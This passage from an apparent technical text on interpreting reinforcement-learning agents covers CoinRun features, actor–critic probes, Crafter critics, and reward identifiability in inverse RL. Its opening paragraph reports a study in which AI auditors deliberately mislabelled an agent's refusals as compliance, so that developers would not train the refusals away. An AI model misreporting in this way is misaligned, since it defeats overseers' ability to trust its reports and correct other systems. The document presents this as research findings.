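Lynch and colleagues tested Petri's auditor for the same motive they had found in the labelling experiment. At the end of each audit, the auditor had to label the agent, knowing that developers would train a non-compliant agent to stop refusing. As auditor, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. When the consequence was reversed, the three made no such errors in 30 runs. In one case the auditor described the refusal accurately in its report and then labelled it as compliance.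 A researcher who read the transcript would catch this, but one who looked only at the labels would learn about the auditor's preferences instead of the agent's.

### Robots in generated video

For a robot, the generator has to produce camera images. A video model trained on recordings of robots can fill the role the simulator had in CoinRun, generating what the cameras would show after each movement the fixed policy chooses. This avoids the risk of damaging a real robot arm or the objects it handles.

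As with jumps in the CoinRun simulator, a video model trained mostly on successful grasps may show a cup rising with the gripper even when the fingers have missed it. The policy would then seem more skilled than it is, and the video would never show how it responds to a dropped cup.

Researchers can check for this by running the same policies on a real robot, but a good overall match may hide the error. Suppose three policies succeed in 40%, 60% and 80% of real trials, and in 70%, 80% and 90% of generated ones. The correlation is perfect and the video model ranks the policies correctly, but each policy fails only half as often in the generated trials as in the real ones. Such a model would be useful for choosing between policies, but researchers would need to replay the generated failures on the real robot to learn how a policy behaves when something goes wrong.

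## Checking the inferences against the agent's network

Researchers who test an agent in generated or altered environments infer what it responds to and which outcomes it pursues from its behaviour and sometimes its value estimate. They can also look inside the agent's network for evidence for or against these inferences, because a computer can record the activity of every neuron at every step.

Three claims about how a network treats an object, such as the coin in CoinRun, are easy to confuse. The network *encodes* the coin if someone could tell from its internal activity whether there is a coin on the screen. The value estimate *responds* to the coin if adding one to the picture changes the estimate. The policy *acts on* the coin if adding or moving one changes what the agent does. The coin can affect the value estimate or the policy only if the network encodes it, but an encoded coin may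 affect only one of them, or neither.

| Claim | Usual test | Why the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes a variable | Train a small model, called a probe, to read the variable from the network's activity | The network may never use the information |
| The value estimate responds to it | Change the variable in the observation and compare the estimates | The policy may ignore the variable |
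| The policy acts on it | Change the variable, or its encoding, and watch the actions | The change may disturb something else |

### Why the critic may not drive the actor

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as a learned measuring instrument, not a second agent. During training, the actor learns to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. The difference is called the advantage:

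$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Once training ends, someone could delete the critic and the agent would play exactly as before.

The critic doesn't even have to be accurate for the actor to learn well. Suppose it only provides a benchmark for the rewards that the agent actually goes on to collect. Its average contribution to the actor's update in a state is then zero, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to one:

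$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,V(s)=V(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=0$$

A critic that overrates one position by ten points makes the actor's updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction. But most algorithms also use the critic's forecasts in place of rewards that haven't arrived, and then its errors can change the average direction too. So the actor may or may not learn the critic's mistakes.

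The actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which predicts value, need different information. If a coin lies to the right along a corridor, the best action is to go right whatever the distance, but the value depends on the distance. A coin five steps to the left gives the same value as one five steps to the right but requires the opposite action. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works through an example in which the ideal representation for predicting value doesn't contain enough information to choose the best action. It also presents the hypothesis that the critic's representation contains more information about which level the agent is in, because the value depends on everything that could still happen there.

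### Features of a CoinRun network

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues examined a CoinRun agent trained for about two billion steps. The agent receives one small image at a time, with the agent's speed painted into the top left corner. A single network produces both its value estimate and its action probabilities. Since the coin is the only reward, the value estimate is roughly the agent's predicted chance of finishing the level, with a small discount for delay.

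The team wanted to know which objects raised or lowered this estimate. They split the network at a hidden layer, so that $V(x)=F(A(x))$, where $A(x)$ is the layer's activity on image *x*, and used a method called integrated gradients:

$$\text{attribution}(x)=A(x)\odot\int_0^1\nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

This method multiplies each neuron's activity by the average gradient of the output with respect to that activity as the whole layer goes from zero to its actual activity. The attributions add up to $V(x)-F(0)$. An ordinary gradient can miss a neuron's contribution entirely. For example, if the output rises one for one with a neuron's activity up to 1 and then levels off, the gradient at an activity of 3 is zero. The average gradient from 0 to 3 is one third, so the method correctly gives the neuron an attribution of 1.

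Hilton and colleagues then combined parts of the layer that tended to contribute together into *features* and labelled each one by looking at the image patches that activated it most. In the third of five convolutional layers, which scan the image for patterns, they found features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left and the edges of platforms.

The agent failed about one in 200 levels, and the features helped explain several of these failures. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent drifted too far right to avoid it. In another, the platform it was going to land on moved out of view. The agent had no memory, so objects stopped affecting its choices once they left the screen. The team chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how often each kind of failure occurs.

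Hilton and colleagues also looked for moments when the outcome differed sharply from the critic's estimate. Once, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching agent activated the buzzsaw feature. The team call these "hallucinations", and neither affected the agent's behaviour. A search for extreme value estimates could easily have returned either image, and an analyst would have learned only about the critic.

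### Blinding the agent to one hazard

To test their labels, the team edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer read a chosen feature. If *v* is the feature's direction in the layer's activity, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which removes the part of the activity that lies along *v* and leaves the rest. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure. The last row is a separate test in which they left the network alone and made the buzzsaws invisible.

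| Levels failed because of | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Failures from buzzsaws rose more than thirtyfold, while failures from other causes didn't rise. This is good evidence that the policy acts on this feature. The comparison with other causes also provides the control missing from the unfinished draft that swapped the buzzsaw direction for a box. The second edit was less precise, since failures from right-moving enemies rose about eightfold, possibly because enemies can turn round.

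Making the buzzsaws invisible increased buzzsaw failures, and the edit produced about 39% of that increase. The team conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. So if removing a feature has no effect on behaviour, the agent may still respond to the object through another feature.

They didn't report the same test for coins. The coin feature contributed positively to the value estimate, but the coin always appeared near a long wall at the end of the level, so the network could have divided the credit between them in many ways. Suppose the estimate should rise by two percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The team point out that the network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, and make nearly the same forecasts.

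The method also depends on varied training. The team trained other agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features made sense. On average, 20% did in agents trained on 100 levels, compared with about 84% in those trained on 100,000. The researchers weren't fully blind to which agent they were judging, and the team consider the link between variety and interpretability highly unproven. If the link holds, the agents with the narrowest training will be the hardest to check by examining their networks, and their behaviour is also the most likely to mislead an analyst.

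### What happened to the coin feature when the coin moved

Moving the coin away from the wall removes the ambiguity in the attributions. When Langosco and colleagues did this, the actor still headed right, and the critic still favoured the position by the wall, with or without the coin. The actor and critic generalised differently even though they were outputs of one network, and any information about the wall that reached the critic through the shared layers was also available to the actor.

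The coin had some effect on the agent's behaviour. The agent ran to the end without the coin slightly less often than a policy that ignored the coin would have. But *CoinRun* shows an agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

Before publication, the team had also tried Hilton and colleagues' tools. They first put the same group's agent into levels with moved coins, and it ignored the coins too. So the attributions on ordinary levels had credited the coin even though the agent's policy didn't pursue it. The team then computed attributions on the altered levels, where the coin generally no longer received positive credit. When they extracted features from those levels, several responded to coins, but only in combination with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team described these results as somewhat inconclusive.

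A commenter agreed with this description of the agent's behaviour but raised several problems with the analysis of its network. The agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from a later version without the speed display in the corner. The altered levels therefore removed information the agent normally received, as well as moving the coin.

The team had also used the altered levels twice, once to choose the features and once to measure their contributions. The coin feature might still have contributed a little without being selected as important. One could check this by choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring the same features' contributions on altered ones.

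Even if the coin feature did contribute less, there would be two possible reasons, because its attribution is roughly its activity multiplied by the effect of that activity on the value estimate. Suppose it contributes 4 points on ordinary levels, from an activity of 0.8 and an effect of 5 points per unit, but only 1 point on altered levels. The activity may have fallen to 0.2, which would mean that the network detects coins poorly in unfamiliar places. Alternatively, the effect may have fallen to 1.25 points per unit while the activity stayed at 0.8, which would mean that the network still detects the coin but the critic uses it less. The comment suggests it was probably a mixture of both, which one could check by recording the activity.

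The comment's last point is that labelling features by their most extreme examples can be misleading. If a feature scores 1 for a platform edge and a further 0.1 for a coin beside it, all the highest-scoring pictures will contain coins, even though the feature mostly tracks platforms. In *Understanding RL Vision*, every top example of one feature showed a buzzsaw, but the feature was often active for platforms without buzzsaws. Generating inputs that maximise a neuron's activity has the same weakness, because it also shows the most extreme case.

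### Whether the network encodes the coin at all

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested an agent that had also trained with the coin at the end. When the coin was moved, the agent could hand control to an expert agent that knew how to reach it. In the simplest versions, it did so whenever it was uncertain about its next action. It most often asked for help at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin.

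The team then trained two helper policies directly on the altered levels to decide when the expert should take over. One received the original image, and the other received only the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer.

| Helper's input | Asks for help when the coin is visible | Asks when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal activity | 6.1% | 13.4% |

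The helper that received the agent's activity tended to ask near ledges, which was useful because many coins were there. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

This goes further than the evidence. The helpers learned to collect reward rather than to detect coins, and the second helper may have relied on the ledge rule because it worked well enough. A probe trained to detect coins would be a more direct test. The second-to-last layer is also where information that isn't needed for choosing an action is most likely to be missing. Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature much earlier, in the third convolutional layer. Both studies would be consistent with an agent that detects the coin in the middle of its network and discards that information before choosing an action, although they used different agents.

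Knowing what a network encodes can also change how we describe an agent's preference. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, trained on yellow lines, usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, as if it cared more about colour than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested agents on this choice and on one between a green line and a red line. Agents' preferences in the two tests were clearly correlated. The paper concludes that an apparent preference for shape comes from the arbitrary colour channel through which an agent detects its goal. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green. An agent that detects the line mainly through the green channel would barely detect a red line, while one that uses the red channel could respond to both the red line and the yellow gem. "Prefers lines" and "prefers yellow" would then both be misleading descriptions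 of what the network had learned to detect.

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in a maze where keys were scarce, it needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, and sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the corner of the screen. Its attempts to reach keys it already had suggest that its policy responds to pictures of keys wherever they appear. An analyst who knew only that the agent collected unnecessary keys might conclude instead that it wanted to own them.

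### Finding value in a Pong player's network

An actor might compute its own estimate of value, separate from the critic's. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for such an estimate in agents that played Pong against each other. They mostly studied an agent whose actor and critic were separate networks.

They first tried to find value without telling the probe what the value was. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth 0.6 to one player should be worth −0.6 to the other. The team recorded each moment from both players' points of view, *s* and $s'$, and trained a probe *v* to give them opposite values. The loss had roughly this form:

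$$\mathcal{L}=\big(v(s)+v(s')\big)^2+\lambda\,I\big(v(s),v(s')\big)$$

The second term, *I*, penalises values close to zero. Without it, the probe could satisfy the first term perfectly by always outputting zero.

This worked in late layers of the value network, with some choices of the second term. In the policy network, the probe instead picked up which side the ball was on and which side it was moving towards. Both satisfy the first term as well as value does, because they also reverse when seen from the opponent's point of view. If the ball is on my side, it is on the opposite side for my opponent, so a probe that outputs 1 for one side and −1 for the other makes no error on this term. In the policy network, these variables were easier to find than value.

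The team then trained probes using the critic's outputs as labels. These probes did recover value from the policy network. This doesn't establish that the actor estimates value, because value in Pong depends on the positions and movements of the ball and paddles, which the actor needs anyway. The probes may have learned to combine these into a value estimate that the actor never computes. A better test would be to change the activity along the probe's direction, without changing the ball's encoded position, and see whether the agent plays differently.

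Dumas and colleagues present the work as an initial exploration. They didn't measure how accurate the probes were, and the critic was poor, rating most positions as about even until the ball had passed the agent. One reader suggested making artificial scenes in which the paddle misses the ball by a steadily increasing distance. That would help separate the ball's side from the value of the position, since the ball could stay on the same side while the agent's chance of returning it fell.

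### Editing the inputs to a critic

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used controlled edits to find out what a critic responds to. Their agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It earned 1 point the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe or mining a diamond, and gained or lost 0.1 when its health changed. The agent received a list of symbols describing the scene instead of an image, so the team could add or remove a single object precisely. They trained the agent for ten billion steps, froze it and recorded 10,000 episodes.

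For each test, they wrote down how an experienced player would rank several versions of a state, then counted how often the critic agreed. For example, only an iron pickaxe can mine a diamond, so a state with both should rank above states missing one or both. The last column of the table gives the score that independent random values would get.

| Expected result | Critic agrees | Random values |
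|---|---|---|
| A diamond with an iron pickaxe ranks above the three other combinations | 95.61% of 3,483 states | 25% |
| Iron ore with a stone pickaxe ranks above the three other combinations | 87.67% of 6,567 | 25% |
| A ripe plant ranks above an unripe one | 99.31% of 1,883 | 50% |
| A late inventory lowers the value in both early and late scenes | 89.06% of 10,000 pairs | 25% |
| Visible water adds most when health and water are both low | 82.25% of 9,473 | 25% or less |
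| A visible cow adds most when health and food are both low | 83.24% of 9,692 | 25% or less |

The critic clearly responds to all these things. It's less clear that it has learned the rule connecting diamonds to pickaxes. Imagine a critic that starts at 0.1, adds 0.5 for a diamond and 0.2 for a pickaxe, and knows nothing about how they interact. It gives the four combinations values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and passes the test every time. To show that the pickaxe matters more when there is a diamond, one would measure the interaction, writing *D* for the diamond, *P* for the pickaxe and a bar for its absence:

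$$V(D,P)-V(D,\bar P)-V(\bar D,P)+V(\bar D,\bar P)$$

For the additive critic, this is zero. Naderi and colleagues argue that owning more items generally lowers the value because it indicates that fewer achievements are left. If an iron pickaxe alone lowers the value, the additive explanation fails. But their inventory test swapped all the items at once, so it can't show the effect of the pickaxe alone.

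The tests of water and food do measure interactions. In 98.47% of states with low health, visible water raised the critic's value estimate more when the agent was low on water than when it was full. This is good evidence that the critic combines what is around the agent with what the agent needs.

The tests of diamonds, iron and plants used states from just before the agent collected the item. The version that should rank highest was therefore always the real state, and the others were edited, so a critic that gave lower values to anything unusual would do well. Adding both a diamond and a pickaxe to states that had neither would test whether the critic was doing this.

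All these results concern the critic. The paper reports no test of whether the policy's actions change when the observation does, though this would only have required recording the policy's output as well. These tests also use a single training run, so another agent might have learned something different.

The paper does connect the critic to one behaviour. The agent entered lava at the end of 69% of episodes, and its value estimate was negative in 71.84% of the states immediately before it did so. Dying in lava carries no penalty in Crafter, while starving costs health and therefore reward. The team interpret this as the agent choosing to end an episode when it expected negative reward from continuing. Crafter does create this incentive, and when they trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped entering lava and completed the two hardest achievements more often. However,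 that training changed both the actor and the critic, so it doesn't show that low value estimates led the first agent into the lava. Value estimates were close to zero for much of each episode, and the paper doesn't report how often they were negative when the agent stayed alive.

### Whether the critic contains a world model

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has an implicit *world model*, meaning it has internalised how the environment works. The term usually refers to something that predicts what will happen next, like the network Ha and Schmidhuber trained to stand in for a game. A critic outputs a single number. It could learn that a diamond in front of an agent with the right pickaxe soon leads to a point, without being able to predict anything else about the scene.

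The states just before success can't distinguish between these explanations, because the reward is only one action away. A better test would use states several steps from the reward. Before testing iron ore, the team excluded 3,281 states in which the agent had the materials to make a new stone pickaxe, since the critic might reasonably assign a high value to iron there even without a pickaxe. Those states could be the most useful. If the critic assigned a high value to the iron only when the agent also had the materials and a crafting table, it would have to combine the crafting rule with the mining rule.

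Having a wooden pickaxe near stone usually lowered the critic's value estimate, although the agent needs that pickaxe to collect stone. The team attributed this to the strong effect of the inventory. The lower estimate could also be correct, since an agent without the pickaxe may still earn a point for making one. The critic is meant to predict future reward, so its estimates can be correct even when they don't follow a rule the analyst has in mind.

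The experiments support the narrower conclusion that the critic has learned several conditions under which reward is likely, including some that depend on combinations of objects and needs. Calling this a world model suggests that the critic can predict the environment in general, which the team didn't test.

### Memory and planning in a foraging agent

A world model would be more useful to an agent that had to plan ahead. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* looks for signs of planning in both behaviour and network activity. Its agents have a recurrent memory and play ForageWorld, a game based on a more complex relative of Crafter. In each episode, they must find food and water and avoid predators in a new arena 96 squares wide, and they can see only a small area around them.

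The agents began by exploring in loops that returned to their starting point. Later, they moved more directly between food patches they had already found. The researchers used a regression model to see which past experiences predicted an agent's next choice of patch. Agents tended to return to patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and to avoid those where they had met predators. An agent trained without a recurrent memory did much worse.

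This is good evidence that memory matters, but the particular preferences are less certain. A recently visited patch will often be close by, and distance isn't among the seven variables in the main regression. An agent that went to the nearest patch it remembered could therefore seem to prefer recently visited ones. Moving a patch in the simulator, or changing how long ago the agent visited it, would help separate these explanations.

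*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, the Kempner Institute's summary of the study, acknowledges that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from a simple rule. The researchers therefore trained linear probes to read the agent's position at other times from its hidden state:

$$\hat p_{t+k}=W_k h_t+b_k$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, a vector of 512 numbers, and $\hat p_{t+k}$ is the predicted position *k* steps later, or earlier if *k* is negative. They trained the probes on the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the last quarter. The probes predicted positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past and future better than chance. The summary calls this a strong indicator of planning.

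A probe could also predict the future from the agent's present position and habits. Suppose the agent tends to drift back towards the centre, so that after *k* steps its expected distance from the centre is half what it was. Along one axis, if its usual spread around the centre stays the same, a probe that knows only its current position can halve that position to predict the later one. The ratio of this prediction's error to the error of assuming that the agent stays put is

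$$\sqrt{\frac{1+0.5}{2}}\approx 0.87$$

The probe beats the simpler prediction by about 13% without finding any plan. Agents in ForageWorld periodically returned to their starting point, and the study based its chance level on how far they moved on average. A stricter comparison would give a second probe the agent's current position, direction and recent path, and test whether the hidden state predicts the agent's future any better than that second probe does.

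Besides training the agents on the reward, the researchers trained them to report their position relative to the starting point. Without this extra training, the probes did no better than chance. The researchers had therefore trained the agents to encode position, though not to predict future positions. The paper nevertheless describes the planning-like behaviour as arising purely through emergent dynamics, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

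Removing the extra training made performance worse in large arenas but not in small ones. This suggests that agents use the encoding when they have far to travel, though they may also have learned differently without the extra training. In small arenas, agents did just as well without an encoding of position that a linear probe could read, so finding the encoding in an agent there would not show that the agent needed it to succeed.

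The researchers could test for planning by changing the hidden state halfway through a journey, so that the probe predicts a different destination but the same current position. If the agent then headed there, its route would depend on the encoded destination. If it carried on as before, the probe would probably have been predicting the agent's habits.

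## What behaviour can settle about an agent's reward function and beliefs

Even an analyst who could watch a frozen agent in every possible environment couldn't answer some questions about its reward function and beliefs. Given a model of the environment and an agent's policy, *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for reward functions that would make the policy a good one. The result is an analyst's explanation of the behaviour, and it may differ from the reward that training maximised.

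### Three squares and an agent that walks right

An agent is in a corridor of three squares, numbered from left to right. It can step left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. It earns $r_i$ each time it arrives in square $i$ (staying put counts as arriving again), and each step of delay halves a reward. The agent always steps right. Which values of $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ would make this the best thing to do?

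Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the standard test, which comes from Ng and Russell's founding work in the field. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for the rewards *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge 0$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are tables of where the agent goes next if it follows its policy or takes action *a*, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The inverse adds up the discounted rewards from arriving in a square and following the policy from then on. The test therefore requires that no single departure from the policy would increase the agent's total discounted reward.

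For the corridor, arriving in square 3 and continuing to step right is worth $2r_3$. Arriving in square 2 is worth $r_2+r_3$, and arriving in square 1 is worth $r_1+\tfrac12 r_2+\tfrac12 r_3$. Comparing left with right in each square leaves just two conditions:

$$r_3\ge r_2,\qquad r_2+r_3\ge 2r_1$$

Very different rewards satisfy both. The last column shows what an agent with each reward would do if someone built a wall between squares 2 and 3 and put the agent to the left of it.

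| Rewards for squares 1, 2, 3 | A natural description | With square 3 walled off |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | wants the right-hand end | no preference |
| 0, 0.9, 1 | wants to be as far right as possible | stays in square 2 |
| 0.4, 0, 1 | likes both ends, the right one more | stays in square 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | wants nothing | no preference |

The wall distinguishes the second reward from the third, although the original corridor couldn't. Amin and Singh give a similar example in a maze. An agent takes the shortest path to a square *x* from every starting point, and some of those paths pass through a square *y*. It may want only *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at *y*. In another maze the agent goes out of its way to visit *y*, so *y* must be rewarding. In a third, it prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four steps away.

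Distance can even measure how much less the agent wants *y* than *x*. Say each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8 and the agent has to settle in one of the two squares. If it chooses *y* at four steps over *x* at eleven, the reward at *y* is at least $0.8^7$, or about 21%, of the reward at *x*.

### What no environment can remove

Amin and Singh distinguish *experimental* ambiguity, which observing the agent in another environment could resolve, from *representational* ambiguity, which no environment could resolve. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every state's reward, never changes which policies are optimal. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh prove that, for rewards that depend only on the state, these are the only changes that leave optimal behaviour the same in every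 environment. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which behaviour is best if the task never ends, but it can if the task does end. A CoinRun episode ends when the player touches the coin, so a large enough bonus for every step would favour avoiding the coin.

Ng, Harada and Russell described a larger family of equivalent rewards in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They wanted to help agents learn faster by giving extra rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

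$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Along any path, after discounting, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does.

Suppose the corridor has a reward of 1 in square 3, and we set $\Phi$ to 4 in square 2 and 0 elsewhere. Stepping into square 2 now earns an extra 2, and stepping out of it costs 4. An agent going right from square 1 gains 2 and then loses 4 one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 2, so the two cancel. The agent's best policy is still to walk right, even though the new reward seems to describe an agent that loves the middle square and hates to leave it. The same change in reward would also leave the best policy unchanged in any other layout with the same discount factor.

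Amin and Singh avoid the problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. The shaping term also depends on the state the agent leaves, unless $\Phi$ is the same in every state, in which case shaping just adds a constant. Their proof that experiments can identify the reward therefore depends partly on defining reward this way.

| Ambiguity | Does a new environment remove it? |
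|---|---|
| Two rewards share an optimal policy here but not elsewhere | yes, if it separates them |
| Multiplying by a positive number | no |
| Adding a constant | no, unless episodes can end early |
| Zero reward everywhere | no |
| Potential-based shaping | no, if the discount stays the same |

Shaping does not harm predictions of behaviour, but it changes the agent's value estimates, which searches for extreme frames rely on. An accurate critic would assign the three corridor squares values of 1, 2 and 2 if trained on the original reward, and 1, −2 and 2 if trained on the shaped reward, because shaping lowers each estimate by $\Phi(s)$. A search for the lowest-valued state would therefore return square 1 for the first agent and square 2 for the second, although both agents walk right from every square.

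### Choosing environments to narrow down the reward

If an agent acts optimally in every environment, an experimenter who can design any environment needs few of them to learn about its reward function. Amin and Singh's procedure first pairs up the states. In each state, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the paired state, so the agent chooses a state it values at least as much as the other. A single environment can contain all the pairs, and each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.

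The experimenter then offers a gamble in each of the remaining states. The agent can stay where it is or take an action that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and the best with probability $1-\alpha$. Suppose a state is worth 0.3 on a scale from worst (0) to best (1). The agent accepts the gamble when the chance of the best state is 0.5, refuses at 0.25 and accepts at 0.375, so after three environments the experimenter knows that the state's reward is between 0.25 and 0.375. The experimenter can run this search on all the states at once, and the number of environments needed grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, for *d* states and an error of $\varepsilon$. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments would be enough.

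Few experimenters have such control. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the experimenter could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They measured the largest error in the estimated reward of any square. With a single maze, the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings had an error above 5. After 25 randomly chosen mazes, the error was 0.97. Their *greedy* method, which chooses each maze so that it is guaranteed to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, reached about the same error after 16 mazes and 0.27 after 25.

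Later work keeps the idea of choosing environments but changes the aim. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses several tasks to infer a reward that generalises to new ones. It notes that working in a single environment leaves the reward ambiguous, even when a person actively helps the learner understand it. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis have the learner look for environments in which no single policy would do well under every reward function that is still plausible. This saves the learner from distinguishing between reward functions when the difference would never affect what anyone should do.

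The maze with sand and grass floors was an environment chosen in the same spirit, though by hand.

### Reward or irrationality

All these methods assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without this assumption, behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The analyst sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$. Every reward function is compatible with that policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy.

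The agent that always steps right in the corridor could be any of these:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| looks ahead and maximises reward | 1 in square 3 | wants the right-hand end and goes there |
| looks ahead and minimises reward | −1 in square 3 | hates the right-hand end and always goes there |
| steps right whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | wants nothing |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step right, 0 for left | wants to step right |
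| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step right, 0 for left | hates stepping right and always does it |

More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows the whole policy and can predict every action.

One would expect a preference for simple explanations to remove the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity and write as *K*. Any pair can be turned into the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and this takes only a few more bits of program. So no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. In the other direction, a few extra bits turn the policy into the pair that ignores all rewards:

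$$K(\pi)-c\ \le\ K(p,R),\qquad K(p_\pi,0)\ \le\ K(\pi)+c$$

Here $p_\pi$ is the planner that always returns $\pi$, and *c* is the small number of extra bits the conversion takes. If the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and *c* is 20, every pair takes at least 980 bits and the indifferent pair takes at most 1,020. The indifferent pair, an absurd explanation, is therefore at most 40 bits longer than the simplest possible one. The two pairs based on immediate reward are similarly short.

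For a human, they argue, a sensible pair is probably much longer. It has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is, including details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it needn't apply to a small trained agent. In the corridor, the sensible pair takes only a few lines of code. But reversing both parts of the pair adds only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants the right-hand end from one that hates it. The proofs also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description.

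How much this matters depends on why the analyst wants to know the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann were thinking of machines that learn what people want in order to help them, and such a machine could do great harm by working towards the opposite of what they want. All the pairs in the table predict the same actions, so any of them will do for someone who only needs to predict an agent that won't change. The differences matter once someone makes the agent more capable or corrects its mistakes. For example, an agent that wanted to reach the left-hand end but confused left with right would turn round once someone fixed the confusion.

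### Replies that add assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People regularly judge one another's preferences and often agree, so they must share assumptions they couldn't have learned from any amount of observation. Any workable method needs some of these assumptions too.

The most common is *noisy rationality*, which supposes that an agent usually picks the better option but sometimes slips:

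$$P(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

A positive $\beta$ rules out the reversed pair because it always makes better actions more likely. It also lets us infer preferences from how often the agent takes each action. If an agent walks past a coin within reach in 90% of levels, the formula gives $\beta(Q_{\text{pass}}-Q_{\text{take}})=\ln 9$, or about 2.2, which implies that the agent prefers to walk past. However, an agent that wanted coins but failed to recognise them in odd places would produce the same figure. The formula models mistakes as random, so it represents any consistent mistake as a preference.

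Other researchers build particular mistakes into the model, such as planning only a few steps ahead or discounting the future inconsistently, and infer the mistake and the preference together. This works if the agent's real mistakes are among those modelled. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a more flexible approach, which starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. They call it promising, but it still assumes that the agent isn't far from rational.

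Another possibility is to look at how the agent reaches its decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has an excellent hand. Only one holding could beat her, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. If her algorithm calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is below a half, she wants him to win.

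This only works if the analyst correctly identifies what the parts of the algorithm represent. A variable named "chance of winning" in a poker program presumably represents the chance of winning, but a direction in a neural network has no name, so the analyst has to label it, and the tests in the previous section show how easily a label can be wrong.

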